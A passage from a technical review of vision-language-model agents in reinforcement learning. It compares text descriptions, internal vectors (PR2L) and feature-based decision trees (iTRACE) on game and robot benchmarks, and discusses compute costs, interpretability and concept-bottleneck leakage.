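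To compute m, a language model either judges directly whether the text matches the true state, or extracts the positions from the text so that a program can compare them with the true ones. One such comparison is the F1 score, which penalises both invented and missing objects. Suppose a FrozenLake map has four holes, and the agent lists three, two of them correctly. Its precision is 2/3 (the share of listed holes that exist) and its recall is 1/2 (the share of existing holes that it listed). F1 combines them as

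2 · (2/3 · 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7,

or about 0.57. Wang and colleagues first tried scoring the text with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, but it was too insensitive to exact positions.

The agent needs the simulator's true state only during training. At test time it has just the image, whereas an agent that depends on simulator captions needs them every time it acts. However, a robot trained in a real kitchen would have no true state to check its descriptions against.

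The largest gain, from 0.61 to 0.79 in Sokoban, came from two changes together. The last row includes both the accuracy reward and a second change, which estimates how good each turn was before dividing the credit among its words. In training, the accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the basic method, while the change in credit alone was less stable.

The gain on the robot arm is weaker evidence. Scores on each of the four arm tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests about eight test cases per task. If so, the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 is two test cases out of 32.

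### Free text, symbols or coordinates

Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the state. The free-text version describes positions in words, such as "upper left of the map" for the player. The symbolic version draws the map with one character per square, and the structured version lists coordinates, such as player [0,0].

| Form of the description | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm |
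| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| free text | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

They conclude that free text suits general tasks and that structured formats are essential for precise manipulation. Results from the two games support the first conclusion well, but the second appears to rest on a single test case. The robot's prompt also listed object positions, so the agent could copy the coordinates. In the games it had to read them from the picture, which Wang and colleagues suggest it did badly.

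Free text may have done well partly because it can be vague. An agent that is unsure of the exact column can still correctly write "upper left", while a wrong coordinate can mislead the reasoning that follows. Vagueness does little harm here because the agent still has the image, unlike an agent that receives only the text.

### Planning in pictures

A model can also plan without words. In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model trained only on images and video frames. Given a picture of a FrozenLake map, it generates a picture of the map after each move until the player reaches the goal. A program works out each move by comparing the picture with the one before it.

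For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its moves as text from the same starting picture. The scores are the percentage of plans that were valid from start to finish and as short as possible. The tests included FrozenLake, a maze, and MiniBehavior, in which the agent has to carry a printer to a table.

| Planner | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text, copying correct plans | 68.6 | 60.9 | 31.3 |
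| pictures, copying correct plans | 75.4 | 59.0 | 33.8 |
| pictures, reinforcement learning | 91.6 | 74.5 | 75.8 |

Without reinforcement learning, the text and picture planners had similar scores. On FrozenLake, a text planner that first wrote out the map as coordinates scored 74.4 per cent, one point below the picture planner, and one that drew the map in symbols scored 73.1. Reinforcement learning raised the picture planner's score to 91.6, while text planners trained with it scored 54.4 or 60.1, depending on the reward.

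One system that plans in pictures beat several that plan in text. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to converting pictures into words, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the planners started from different models and the picture planner had an extra first stage of training on random walks. Xu and colleagues added this stage because a planner trained on correct plans kept generating nearly the same moves and had little to learn from rewards.

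The layouts written by the text planners are more direct evidence that the planners misread the maps. Of the layouts in coordinates, 25.7 per cent were wrong, as were 22.3 per cent of those in symbols. The coordinate planner failed on FrozenLake at almost the same rate, 25.6 per cent. It may have failed mainly on the maps it misread, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often wrong layouts and failures coincided.

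Such errors can arise even when the model reads single squares well. If it gets each square right with probability q, and errors are independent, it gets a map of n squares entirely right with probability

qⁿ.

At q = 0.98, it reads a whole 4 by 4 map correctly only 72 per cent of the time, because 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72.

### What a small network learned from pixels

Besides poor perception, these agents may be held back by poor exploration. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* that exploration is the main difficulty for large models. Their method, SCOUT, first trains a small network by trial and error. The large model then copies the small network's successful play before learning from rewards itself.

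In most of their experiments, the agents received an exact text version of the game. They also tested picture versions of FrozenLake and Sokoban, with a small convolutional network as the scout and Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the large model:

| Agent | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| small convolutional network | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| VLM, untrained | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| VLM, reinforcement learning only | 0.70 | 0.57 |
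| VLM, copying the small network | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| VLM, copying, then reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The small network, which used no text, did far better than the VLM trained directly on rewards. Studies of VLM agents often leave out this kind of pixel baseline. On games this simple, an ordinary image network can be a better choice than a VLM with or without captions.

The last row shows that the VLM could also play well from pictures. Its demonstrations contained moves but no descriptions, since SCOUT leaves the space for reasoning blank. During later reinforcement learning, the model had to write out its reasoning again, but in games with short actions, such as FrozenLake, it sometimes wrote the move twice instead. The model therefore did not need accurate written descriptions to play well.

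VAGEN used the same VLM, and with free reasoning its agents scored 0.68 on FrozenLake and 0.57 on Sokoban, almost the same as SCOUT's agent with reinforcement learning alone. VAGEN's full method, which rewards accurate descriptions, raised its scores to 0.74 and 0.79, while SCOUT's demonstrations raised its agent's scores to 0.95 on both tasks. Demonstrations seem to have helped more than rewards for accurate descriptions, although the maps may differ between the studies.

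SCOUT's text versions of the games also show that an accurate description does not guarantee that an agent can solve the task. A language model with three billion weights received the exact grid, so it had no image to misread. Trained directly on rewards, it scored 0.87 on FrozenLake without slipping but only 0.37 on Sokoban with one box. Similarly, text did not solve VIPER's exploration problem in ALFWorld.

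### Better play without much better perception

An agent that learns to play well from pictures might be reading them better or only choosing better moves. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* by asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B questions about game pictures at several points during reinforcement learning. For FrozenLake, they asked how many holes were on a 4 by 4 map. The maps had between zero and eight holes, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

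The agent's success rate in the game rose from 16 to 78 per cent during training. Before training, it counted the holes correctly on 29 per cent of maps, and accuracy on such questions rose by at most about 11 points in any of the four environments. The trained agent therefore still miscounted the holes on most maps. An agent can find a safe route by checking only the squares along it, but it has to identify every hole to count them correctly.

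Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the number of holes from the model's internal values. Probes on the image encoder's output stayed between 66 and 69 per cent accurate throughout training, while probes on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The later layers can only transform the information they receive from the encoder, so reinforcement learning seems to have made existing information easier to use.

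Even before training, a probe recovered the number of holes from the model's middle layer 81 per cent of the time, while the model stated it correctly 29 per cent of the time. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of this exact question. Still, a VLM's words can leave out much of what its internal values contain. This is a reason to give a policy those values directly, as Chen, Mees and colleagues did with their promptable representations.

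The language model's attention to the image also increased slightly during training. To test whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the image in the later layers of the untrained model. Its accuracy at counting holes rose from 29 to 34 per cent. This supports attention as part of the explanation, but most of the errors remained.

Zhang and colleagues trained another version of the model to copy 2,400 expert runs per environment, but this did not improve its answers to questions about new pictures at all. In FrozenLake, the expert's reasoning was generated from the true positions of the player, the goal and nearby obstacles, so the text the model learned to reproduce was accurate.

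Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, found a similar pattern outside games, using four VLMs and 17 sets of visual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they gave it a detailed description of the image written by a stronger model. If it then answered correctly, better perception could fix the error. They also gave the weaker model's description to the stronger model to find errors that better reasoning could fix.

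Reinforcement learning brought larger gains on question sets where better descriptions fixed fewer of the errors and reasoning accounted for more of the fixable ones. This may be why captions helped so much in *Gym-V*, where they supplied the accurate perception that agents were slow to learn from rewards.

### How well current models read a grid

In the FrozenLake tests from 2024, neither LLaVA nor GPT-4o did much better than guessing at whether a square was safe. The closest 2026 comparison is the set of *Gym-V* scores for untrained models. In its algorithmic category, most problems require the model to work something out from a picture of a grid, such as the distance from every square to the nearest target. The scores are percentages:

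| Model | Algorithmic problems | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.2 | 13.5 |

A high score requires both good perception and good reasoning, while a low score could come from a failure in either. If a problem depends on all 16 squares of a 4 by 4 grid, a model must read about 99.7 per cent of squares correctly to get 95 per cent of such problems right. Gemini 3 Pro therefore reads grids much more accurately than the models that described FrozenLake in 2023 and 2024. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so Gemini 3 Pro's score is a minimum for what is now possible.

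Models can still plan less accurately on larger grids. Xu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned correctly on 98.0 per cent of 3 by 3 FrozenLake maps but only 38.8 per cent of 6 by 6 maps. The larger map has four times as many squares, so misreading squares at a constant rate would alone have lowered the score only to about 0.98⁴, or 92 per cent. Either the model read smaller squares less accurately, or it had trouble planning longer routes.

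Small models have improved much less. When Zhang and colleagues gave other models the question about counting holes, LLaVA-v1.6 (seven billion parameters) got 41.7 per cent right, the newer Qwen3-VL-4B got 42.2 per cent, and Gemma-3-4B got 24.4 per cent. An agent that needs a small, fast model to describe images may gain little from replacing LLaVA with either of the other two.

Naming an object is easier for small models than reading a grid. Given nine options, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly identified the object straight ahead in 79 per cent of pictures from a simulated home. *Gym-V* also includes arcade games, but no model got far enough in 200 steps to earn much reward, so these games provide little evidence about perception.

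A model that reads an image well must also include the relevant details in its description. Yang and colleagues tested this by having each of their four VLMs describe an image without knowing the question, then answer from the description alone. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when the models answered from the image. For general visual questions, then, a model's own description contains nearly everything the model could have used to answer. The FrozenLake probes suggest that a model can encode much more than it can use in its answers, and SCOUT's small network learned to play from the pixels without describing them in words.

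## Alternatives to text input, and the computing cost of each

A small image network like SCOUT's also takes much less computation to run than a VLM, which matters because an agent may need millions of steps to learn a task, and each step produces a new image. Two systems use a VLM's knowledge without giving the policy a written description. In PR2L, by Chen, Mees and colleagues, the policy receives the VLM's internal vectors instead of its words, so the VLM still has to run at every step. In iTRACE, from *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a VLM helps to set up a fast image network and is not used after that.

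### The cost of one step

VIPER's PPO stage took about 200 hours for roughly 500,000 steps on each kind of household task, which comes to

200 × 3,600 / 500,000 = 1.44 seconds per step.

Aissi and colleagues used four H100s, powerful data-centre processors, so each step took almost six seconds of processor time. Training on all six kinds of task would take about 4,800 processor-hours, plus 480 for the behavioural cloning beforehand.

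Describing the images probably took up little of VIPER's 1.44 seconds per step, because Florence-2 is far smaller than Mistral-7B, which has to score every permitted command and then learn from the results. The 1.44 seconds also include the simulator's running time. In KAGE-Bench, an ordinary pixel agent playing a much simpler game gets through about 4,600 steps a second. At VIPER's pace, that agent's 25 million steps would take more than a year.

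Measurements of VLMs on their own give a better idea of how much computing the describing step takes. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed several open models on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Each query contained two images and a goal, and the model only had to answer with a digit indicating which image was closer to the goal. The table's last two columns multiply the time per query by the number of steps in VIPER's PPO stage and in a KAGE-Bench run. The first row is for a small convolutional network from iTRACE, which processed images in batches of 32, probably on different hardware.

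| Model | Seconds per query | 500,000 steps | 25 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small convolutional network | 0.0001 | 1 minute | 52 minutes |
| CLIP | 0.03 | 4 hours | 9 days |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.20 | 28 hours | 58 days |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.25 | 35 hours | 72 days |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.38 | 53 hours | 110 days |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.17 | 7 days | 339 days |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.36 | 60 days | 8 years |

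A full description would normally take longer, because a paragraph may need a hundred tokens or more. Gemma seems to have been slow because of memory limits, since its 12.2 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 24 gigabytes, which is all the memory the card has. Despite the long wait, Gemma picked the right image only 50 to 54 per cent of the time on each of ten tasks, where guessing gives 50.

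### Running the model less often

With a frozen VLM, the program can store the description of each image and look it up if the same image comes up again, instead of generating a new one. On FrozenLake's default map, the agent chooses a move on only 11 squares, so a few dozen stored descriptions should cover all of training. Reuse would also guarantee that the same image always gives the same text. It would help little in a first-person game, where the exact same image rarely comes up twice.

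Storing the VLM's output vectors also saves computing because training goes over the same experience several times. PR2L's Minecraft agents make ten passes over each batch of experience, but the VLM only has to process each image once. The saving is larger for recorded data. In PR2L's main experiment with simulated homes, the policy made 40 passes over about 1.1 million recorded steps, so storing the vectors avoids more than 40 million runs of the VLM. The stored vectors can't be reused if training also changes the VLM's weights, because they would be out of date.

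Using a smaller model to describe images also saves time, and it did not reduce VIPER's performance. However, a small model is not enough to both interpret images and choose commands. When Aissi and colleagues trained Florence-2 to choose commands directly from images, it succeeded on 42 per cent of the Pick tasks, compared with 80 per cent when Florence-2 described the images and Mistral-7B chose the commands.

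A VLM can also work in the background. *Found-RL* (2026) trains driving agents in a simulator using actions suggested by a VLM with one billion weights. The VLM processes images in batches from several copies of the simulator, which spreads the fixed overhead of each run. The agents do not wait for its suggestions. Each stored step records whether a suggestion has arrived, and training proceeds without one if it has not. In the most successful version, the share of completed routes rose from 38 to 60 per cent, averaged over three training runs. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) similarly has a VLM score stored clips in the background to decide which ones the agent should learn from. Until a clip's score arrives, the program uses the average of earlier scores.

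A late answer is still useful in these systems because it concerns a step the agent has already taken. A policy that takes a description as input needs it before acting, and could use an old one only if the facts in it change slowly. In *WISE* (2026), a Minecraft agent keeps a record of the objects it has found and their locations. It selects informative frames and sends them to a VLM once 16 have accumulated or 25 seconds have passed. Meanwhile, it acts on the latest version of the record and a short-term memory of its surroundings. A typical task needs only 200 to 300 frames. Such a record could store the position of a forest, but it would not help an agent dodge a fireball in Doom.

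A small network can also be trained on the VLM's answers and then used in its place, which researchers call distillation. *VLM-AR3L* queries a VLM about 50 pairs of images per 1,000 steps and trains a small network on the answers to provide a reward at every step. This cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 20. Agents also learned better from the small network than from the VLM's direct answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain that training on many answers evens out some of the VLM's mistakes.

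*Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (Shi, Zhang and Lu, 2026) trained a robot policy with 158 million weights to imitate one with seven billion. A VLM supplied extra guidance only during training. The small policy performed almost as well as the large one. It made 12.5 decisions a second, which is only 3.28 times as fast as the large policy, although it is 44 times smaller.

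### Vectors instead of words

PR2L, short for promptable representations for reinforcement learning, keeps the VLM running but throws away what it writes. Given an image o and a prompt c, the VLM generates an answer x. The policy π then receives φ(o, c, x), the vectors that the VLM computed along the way:

x ~ p(· | o, c) → z = φ(o, c, x) → a ~ π(· | z)

Each layer of the VLM computes a vector for every token, including pieces of the image, words of the prompt and words of the answer. PR2L takes these vectors from the last two layers. Their number depends on the length of the answer, so a small added layer condenses them into one vector of fixed length. Reinforcement learning trains this layer and the rest of the policy, while the VLM stays frozen.

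The prompt is a question whose answer would help the agent choose an action, rather than a request for the action itself. For a robot looking for a toilet, an example is "Would a toilet be found here?" The answer is useful even when no toilet is in view, because the robot should explore a bathroom rather than a dining room.

Chen and colleagues discard the text because VLMs sometimes describe things that are not there and sometimes fail to report what their vectors encode. Even an accurate answer can lose detail. When they asked InstructBLIP, the VLM in their Minecraft experiments, whether an animal was on the left, on the right or in the middle of the screen, it gave the same answer every time. But a simple linear classifier could recover the position from the average of the answer's vectors, even when the question was only whether the animal was there. A text-based agent that relied on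 those identical answers would face severe aliasing.

They also found a cheap way to choose a prompt without training an agent for each candidate. They recorded short videos with and without each animal and counted how often the VLM correctly answered whether it was there. One version of the prompt began with a hint about the animal's colour, such as "Spiders in Minecraft are black." The figures are percentages of correct answers:

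| Animal | Plain question, animal present | Plain question, animal absent | With colour hint, animal present | With colour hint, animal absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spider | 22 | 100 | 73 | 95 |
| cow | 71 | 45 | 98 | 2 |
| sheep | 88 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The hint helped with spiders, which look least like their real counterparts. With cows and sheep, it made the VLM answer yes to almost every picture. Chen and colleagues suspect that the prompt was unlike anything in the VLM's training, because people rarely write that sheep are white. They used the hint only for spiders.

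### Results in Minecraft

The agents had to fight four kinds of monster, milk a cow and shear a sheep. They learned with PPO for 100,000 steps, or 150,000 for the spider. The main comparison is with an agent that received vectors from the VLM's image encoder, which do not depend on the prompt. A third agent asked the VLM for an action and learned to improve on its answer. The last column is an agent that used MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos. The scores are numbers of successes, averaged over the middle half of 16 training runs:

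| Task | PR2L | Image encoder | VLM asked for an action | MineCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 97.6 | 51.2 | 71.5 | 176.9 |
| Cow | 223.4 | 95.2 | 128.6 | 194.4 |
| Sheep | 37.0 | 23.0 | 26.2 | 23.1 |
| Zombie | 24.6 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 56.6 |
| Enderman | 52.2 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 72.1 |
| Pigman | 46.4 | 36.8 | 35.1 | 189.0 |

PR2L beat the image encoder on five tasks and matched it on the Enderman task. The VLM computes its later vectors from the same encoder's output, so the gain came from how the VLM processed the image after receiving the prompt. MineCLIP did much better than PR2L against most monsters. Endermen and pigmen exist only in Minecraft, and Chen and colleagues think a VLM trained on ordinary pictures represents them poorly.

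The PR2L experiments also included Dreamer v3, which learns from pixels without a pretrained model and did far worse than PR2L on five of the six tasks. But all the agents had the same number of steps, not the same computing time. PR2L's policies make three to five decisions a second, so 100,000 steps take between six and nine hours, not counting training. A faster pixel agent could gather more experience in that time, and the experiments don't show which agent would then do better.

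### Which vectors matter

Chen and colleagues also tested four other setups. In the first, the prompt was empty. In the second, the VLM did not generate an answer, so the policy received only the vectors for the image and the prompt. The third removed the colour hint from the spider prompt and added one to the cow and sheep prompts. In the fourth, they gave the image-encoder agent a perfect signal for whether the target was in view.

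| Version | Spider | Cow | Sheep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR2L | 97.6 | 223.4 | 37.0 |
| empty prompt | 72.6 | 116.6 | 23.8 |
| no answer | 66.6 | 160.2 | 26.1 |
| other prompt | 80.1 | 80.5 | 27.8 |
| image encoder and perfect detector | 58.0 | 178.4 | 27.4 |

Leaving out the answer reduced successes by about 30 per cent on each task. Although PR2L discards the words, the policy seems to benefit from the vectors that the VLM computes while generating them. In Minecraft the answer is only six tokens long, so generating it adds little computation. The differences between versions are often no larger than the uncertainty, especially for the spider, where PR2L's standard error is about 15. The wrong prompt clearly harmed performance only for the cow, although the colour hint had also made the answers useless for the sheep.

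The last row is the closest this study comes to testing text. A perfect detector gives the policy the correct answer to the question, yet PR2L scored higher on average, so its vectors probably contain more than a yes or no. But no agent in the study received an embedding of a full written description, so the results don't show how PR2L compares with the pipeline that Rahman and Xue used for FrozenLake.

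Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, compared vectors from many VLMs in a different setting, where a robot arm learns from videos that do not record the robot's actions. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a second network predicts the next frame from the current frame and the code. If only the arm moves, the code comes to represent the arm's action. When Nikulin and colleagues put videos in the background, the code also captured the background motion, and the robot almost never succeeded.

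The second network therefore predicted a VLM's vector for the next frame instead of its pixels. With the best VLM, success rose by up to six times. The best prompt instructed the VLM not to describe the background and to focus on the arm and the object, which filters out the background without producing any text. The VLM supplies only training targets, so the finished robot policy runs without it.

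The best vectors in this study came from averaging over the prompt's tokens in the next-to-last layer, so the VLM does not need to generate an answer. This differs from the PR2L result, perhaps because PR2L can learn how to combine the vectors instead of simply averaging them. Molmo gave the best vectors and Gemma-3 the worst, even though Gemma-3 is newer.

### Results in simulated homes

Chen and colleagues also tested PR2L in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real homes. The agent has to find a toilet, bed, sofa, television, plant or chair. It learned by behavioural cloning from about 7,550 human demonstrations and was tested in 20 homes not in the training data. The prompt for a bed was "Would a bed be found here? Why or why not?", and a second version left out "Why or why not?" The table gives success rates over 2,000 test runs. VC-1 is an image encoder pretrained for robotics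 and similar tasks.

| Policy input | Success, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| PR2L, with reasons | 41.9 |
| PR2L, without reasons | 27.8 |
| VC-1 | 15.8 |
| the VLM's own image encoder | 11.6 |

Prompting the VLM for reasons raised success by 14 points, again without giving the policy the generated text. One answer was that the room was a bedroom and toilets are usually in bathrooms. An agent with vectors that encode this can leave an unfamiliar bedroom without searching it. Generating reasons also took more computation, since the VLM produced 32 to 48 tokens per image instead of the six in Minecraft.

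The advantage applies to training with little data. An earlier VC-1 agent reached 60.3 per cent after training on more than ten times as many demonstrations, using images altered to prevent overfitting. LangNav's captions showed the same pattern.

PR2L also helped when the agent learned from rewards in recorded runs. In a simpler version of the task, an agent using PR2L with the prompt "What room is this?" succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 35.2 per cent for one using unprompted image vectors. Chen and colleagues suggest that PR2L's vectors make it easier to connect a situation with the right action but do not help an agent explore.

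The drawback of PR2L is that nobody can read the policy's input. A person could print the text answer that PR2L discards, but that answer may be wrong even when the vectors encode the correct information, as with the positions of the Minecraft animals.

### A short list of readable numbers

iTRACE goes the other way. It keeps the input readable but replaces sentences with a few named numbers, such as the position of a skier. A VLM decides which numbers to use, so it still does some of the work of a human designer. The researchers tested it on Atari Skiing, on BabyAI, where an agent must find a red ball in a grid world, and on Highway, a simple driving game.

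First, the researchers gave GPT-4o basic facts about the game and several pictures, and asked it to list the features that matter for choosing the next move. They asked 50 times and took the most common answer. For Skiing, the list contained the skier's position and sideways speed, and the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree. They also asked it to mark each feature that requires more than one frame, such as speed. The Doom descriptions left out this kind of information.

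Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program to extract the features. The program receives the picture and the output of Segment Anything, a model that outlines every distinct region in an image, and must identify which outlines are the skier, the poles and the trees. The researchers requested 50 programs for each game, removed any that crashed or gave the same output for every picture, grouped the rest by identical outputs, and used one from the largest group.

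For Skiing, 72 per cent of the programs agreed. For BabyAI and Highway, the largest group that agreed was only two programs out of 50 (4 per cent). The researchers attribute this mainly to the programs scaling relative distances differently, which would be harmless. Even so, agreement between two programs is weak evidence that either is correct.

Finally, the researchers ran the chosen program on 10,000 images from each game and trained small convolutional networks to reproduce its output. On test images, the networks matched the program's yes-or-no features between 95 and 100 per cent of the time, and most of their positions were close to the program's. For Skiing, the largest average squared error was 0.0039, which means a typical error of about 6 per cent of the picture's width or height. Highway had one much larger error, apparently in the position of the car ahead in the same lane, which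 matters for driving. All these scores compare the networks with the program, so they don't measure the program's own mistakes.

### How much time the small network saves

The researchers timed both ways of extracting features from 32 images:

| Game | Segmentation and program | Small network | Approximate ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skiing | 76.2 s | 0.004 s | 20,000 |
| BabyAI | 187.2 s | 0.097 s | 1,900 |
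| Highway | 173.0 s | 0.084 s | 2,000 |

The ratios are smaller for BabyAI and Highway because those games needed larger networks. The slow column is the time taken to segment the images and run the program on them one at a time. The VLM had already written the program, so none of these figures measures how fast a VLM writes text. Segmenting a Skiing image and running the program on it takes 2.4 seconds, which is longer than most of the VLM queries timed in *VLM-AR3L*.

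Training the small network is worthwhile when the agent takes many more steps than the network needs examples. If the slow method takes s seconds per image and the network takes f, then N examples and T steps take

N·s + T·f

seconds, compared with T·s for using the slow method throughout. Labelling 10,000 Skiing images takes about 6.6 hours, and a million steps with the network then add about two minutes. A million steps with the slow method would take four weeks.

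The saving for Skiing is less certain because the main text describes the network's input as raw images, while the appendix describes it as a segmented image. If the agent had to segment each image first, most of the saving would disappear.

A text-based agent could use the same method, with a small network that learns to predict the text embedding directly from the image. But this network takes pixels as input, so a new background might cause errors even if the VLM would have handled it correctly. iTRACE has the same weakness. The paper describes it as generalising to unseen environments, meaning that researchers can apply the method to a new game. Its experiments did not include testing an agent with colours different from those used in training.

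The method involved some human work, although they describe it as free of human involvement. They rewrote by hand the part of the program that calculates speeds so that it could process many images at once, and they designed different networks for different games.

### A decision tree as the policy

The policy in iTRACE is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether the ball is more than two squares ahead. An ordinary tree is hard to train with PPO, which improves a policy through many small adjustments. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so there is no sign of which direction is better. During training, iTRACE therefore computes a soft answer between 0 and 1 for each question:

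y = σ( α(w·x − b) )

Here x is the feature, w and b set the threshold, α sets how sharply the answer changes between no and yes, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Take w = 1, b = 2 and α = 3. A ball 3 squares ahead gives y = 0.95, and a ball 1 square ahead gives 0.05. At 2 squares, y is 0.5, and a small change in b changes y noticeably, which gives PPO a gradient to train on. After training, the tree rounds every answer to yes or no.

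Each branch ends in a formula that scores the possible actions with a weighted sum of a few features. In one BabyAI example, no wall blocks the agent and the ball is out of view. The path through the tree leads to turning left, which is a sensible way to search. In another, the ball is ahead and a wall is to the left, and the agent moves forward.

The researchers report that the tree performed close to a convolutional network trained on pixels in all three games, and better than an ordinary neural network given the same features. They show the scores only in a chart, with five test runs per agent. The ordinary network's worse performance is surprising, since it can represent more complicated policies than a small tree. It may have needed different training settings. The researchers also had GPT-4o and Claude write decision trees directly, without reinforcement learning, and concluded that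 VLMs cannot produce valid policies on their own.

The near tie with pixels suggests that a short list of numbers, from six for BabyAI to eleven for Highway, contains most of the information these games require. Echchahed and Castro similarly describe a good representation as one that is small enough to learn from quickly but has enough information for the best policy. However, all three games are simple, and a fixed list can't include anything unexpected. If a second tree blocked the skier, the policy would receive only the nearest tree's position, whereas a written description could mention both.

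The researchers did not test whether people understand the trees. They cite an earlier study with human participants that supports this kind of tree, and they treat good performance as a sign that the features are meaningful. But the pixel network, which they call an uninterpretable black box, performed about as well, so a high score cannot show that people can follow a policy's decisions.

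## What a readable description reveals about a decision

Someone who wants to understand an agent's decision may be asking any of four things:

- What information did the agent receive?
- Did the information match the image?
- Which words affected the action?
- Why did those words lead to that action?

Printing the description shows what text the agent received. A person can then check that text against the image, as in VIPER, where this comparison revealed the missing egg. Finding out which words mattered takes experiments, such as changing a word and recording whether the action changes. The reason for the action usually stays hidden, because a neural network computes it from the text embedding through layers of arithmetic that people can't read as an argument. A decision tree like iTRACE's is an exception, since a person can follow its tests from the input to the action.

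### What a text-only agent cannot use

Text-only input does provide one firm guarantee. Let hₜ stand for all the descriptions the agent has received up to step t, together with its own earlier actions. If the policy receives nothing else, then

P(aₜ | hₜ, o₁, …, oₜ) = P(aₜ | hₜ).

Once we know the text and the earlier actions, the images cannot help us predict a text-based agent's next action. It's much harder to rule out an influence on a pixel agent. In Pong, for example, maps of the important pixels did not show how heavily agents relied on the enemy's paddle.

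However, the guarantee covers the exact text, which can carry information beyond its meaning. A VLM might write "a figure stands on the ice" when the ice is blue and "a person is standing on ice" when it is red. Neither sentence mentions colour, but a policy could learn to respond to them differently. If a description has ten places where either of two words would fit, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions with the same meaning, enough to encode ten yes-or-no facts about the image.

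VLMs use different words in different settings. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, showed seven VLMs photographs of animals and food and asked for the general characteristics of the breed or dish, so the setting should have made no difference. But the mix of words differed significantly between close-ups and wider scenes for 87 of 210 combinations of model and breed, and for 40 of 56 of model and dish. Chance alone would produce about 10 and 3 significant differences, respectively. The photographs also differed in other ways, such as the animal's pose, so the background may not explain all of these differences.

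### Leaks in the bottleneck

Researchers have studied a similar problem, called leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These models score an image for named concepts, such as black wings, and then use those scores to predict an answer, such as a bird's species. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model used two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", to predict whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. A second network, which made the odd-or-even prediction from the concept outputs, should then have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it reached 69 per cent. It received probabilities instead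 of yes-or-no answers, and small differences in how much a digit resembled a four revealed information about its shape.

Words are more like yes-or-no answers than probabilities, which limits this kind of leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the images than expected, so a paragraph with dozens of words may still leak information.

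Leakage can be worse when all parts of the model are trained together. In another test, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had only two concept scores. A network given the true values of two facts scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it must have encoded information about the third fact in its two concept scores. Rewards could similarly push a VLM to hide useful information in its choice of words, but only if its weights aren't frozen.

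Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, rely on this separation. A frozen VLM writes captions, and a text classifier identifies the object from the captions alone. They call the design "leakage-free" by construction, since the classifier never receives pixels and cannot influence the captions. They still had to delete the object class names from the captions so that the classifier could not copy the answer. The captions' wording can also still vary with the background.

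*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models for leaks by retraining them with the concept labels shuffled among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. Some models passed, but one remained almost as accurate as before. For a text agent, researchers could instead have a program extract the facts from each description and rewrite them in a fixed template. If performance fell even though the template kept every fact, the agent had been using the wording.

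Information leaks more obviously when the policy receives something besides the text. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes such side channels as a direct route for information to bypass the concepts. When captions accompany an image, the policy can still use the pixels, and PR2L gives the policy the VLM's internal vectors. Even VIPER has a small side channel in its list of permitted commands. In all these cases, the agent may have used an object that the description doesn't mention.

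Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. If the concepts for classifying animals do not include scales, a model restricted to those concepts may be bad at recognising reptiles. Letting extra information through can restore the accuracy, and the model can still respond sensibly when a person corrects its concepts if it was trained for such corrections. This trade is reasonable if accuracy matters most, but it gives up the strongest advantage of a text-only agent, which is that a person can rule out an influence by reading the text.

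### A memory that people can read

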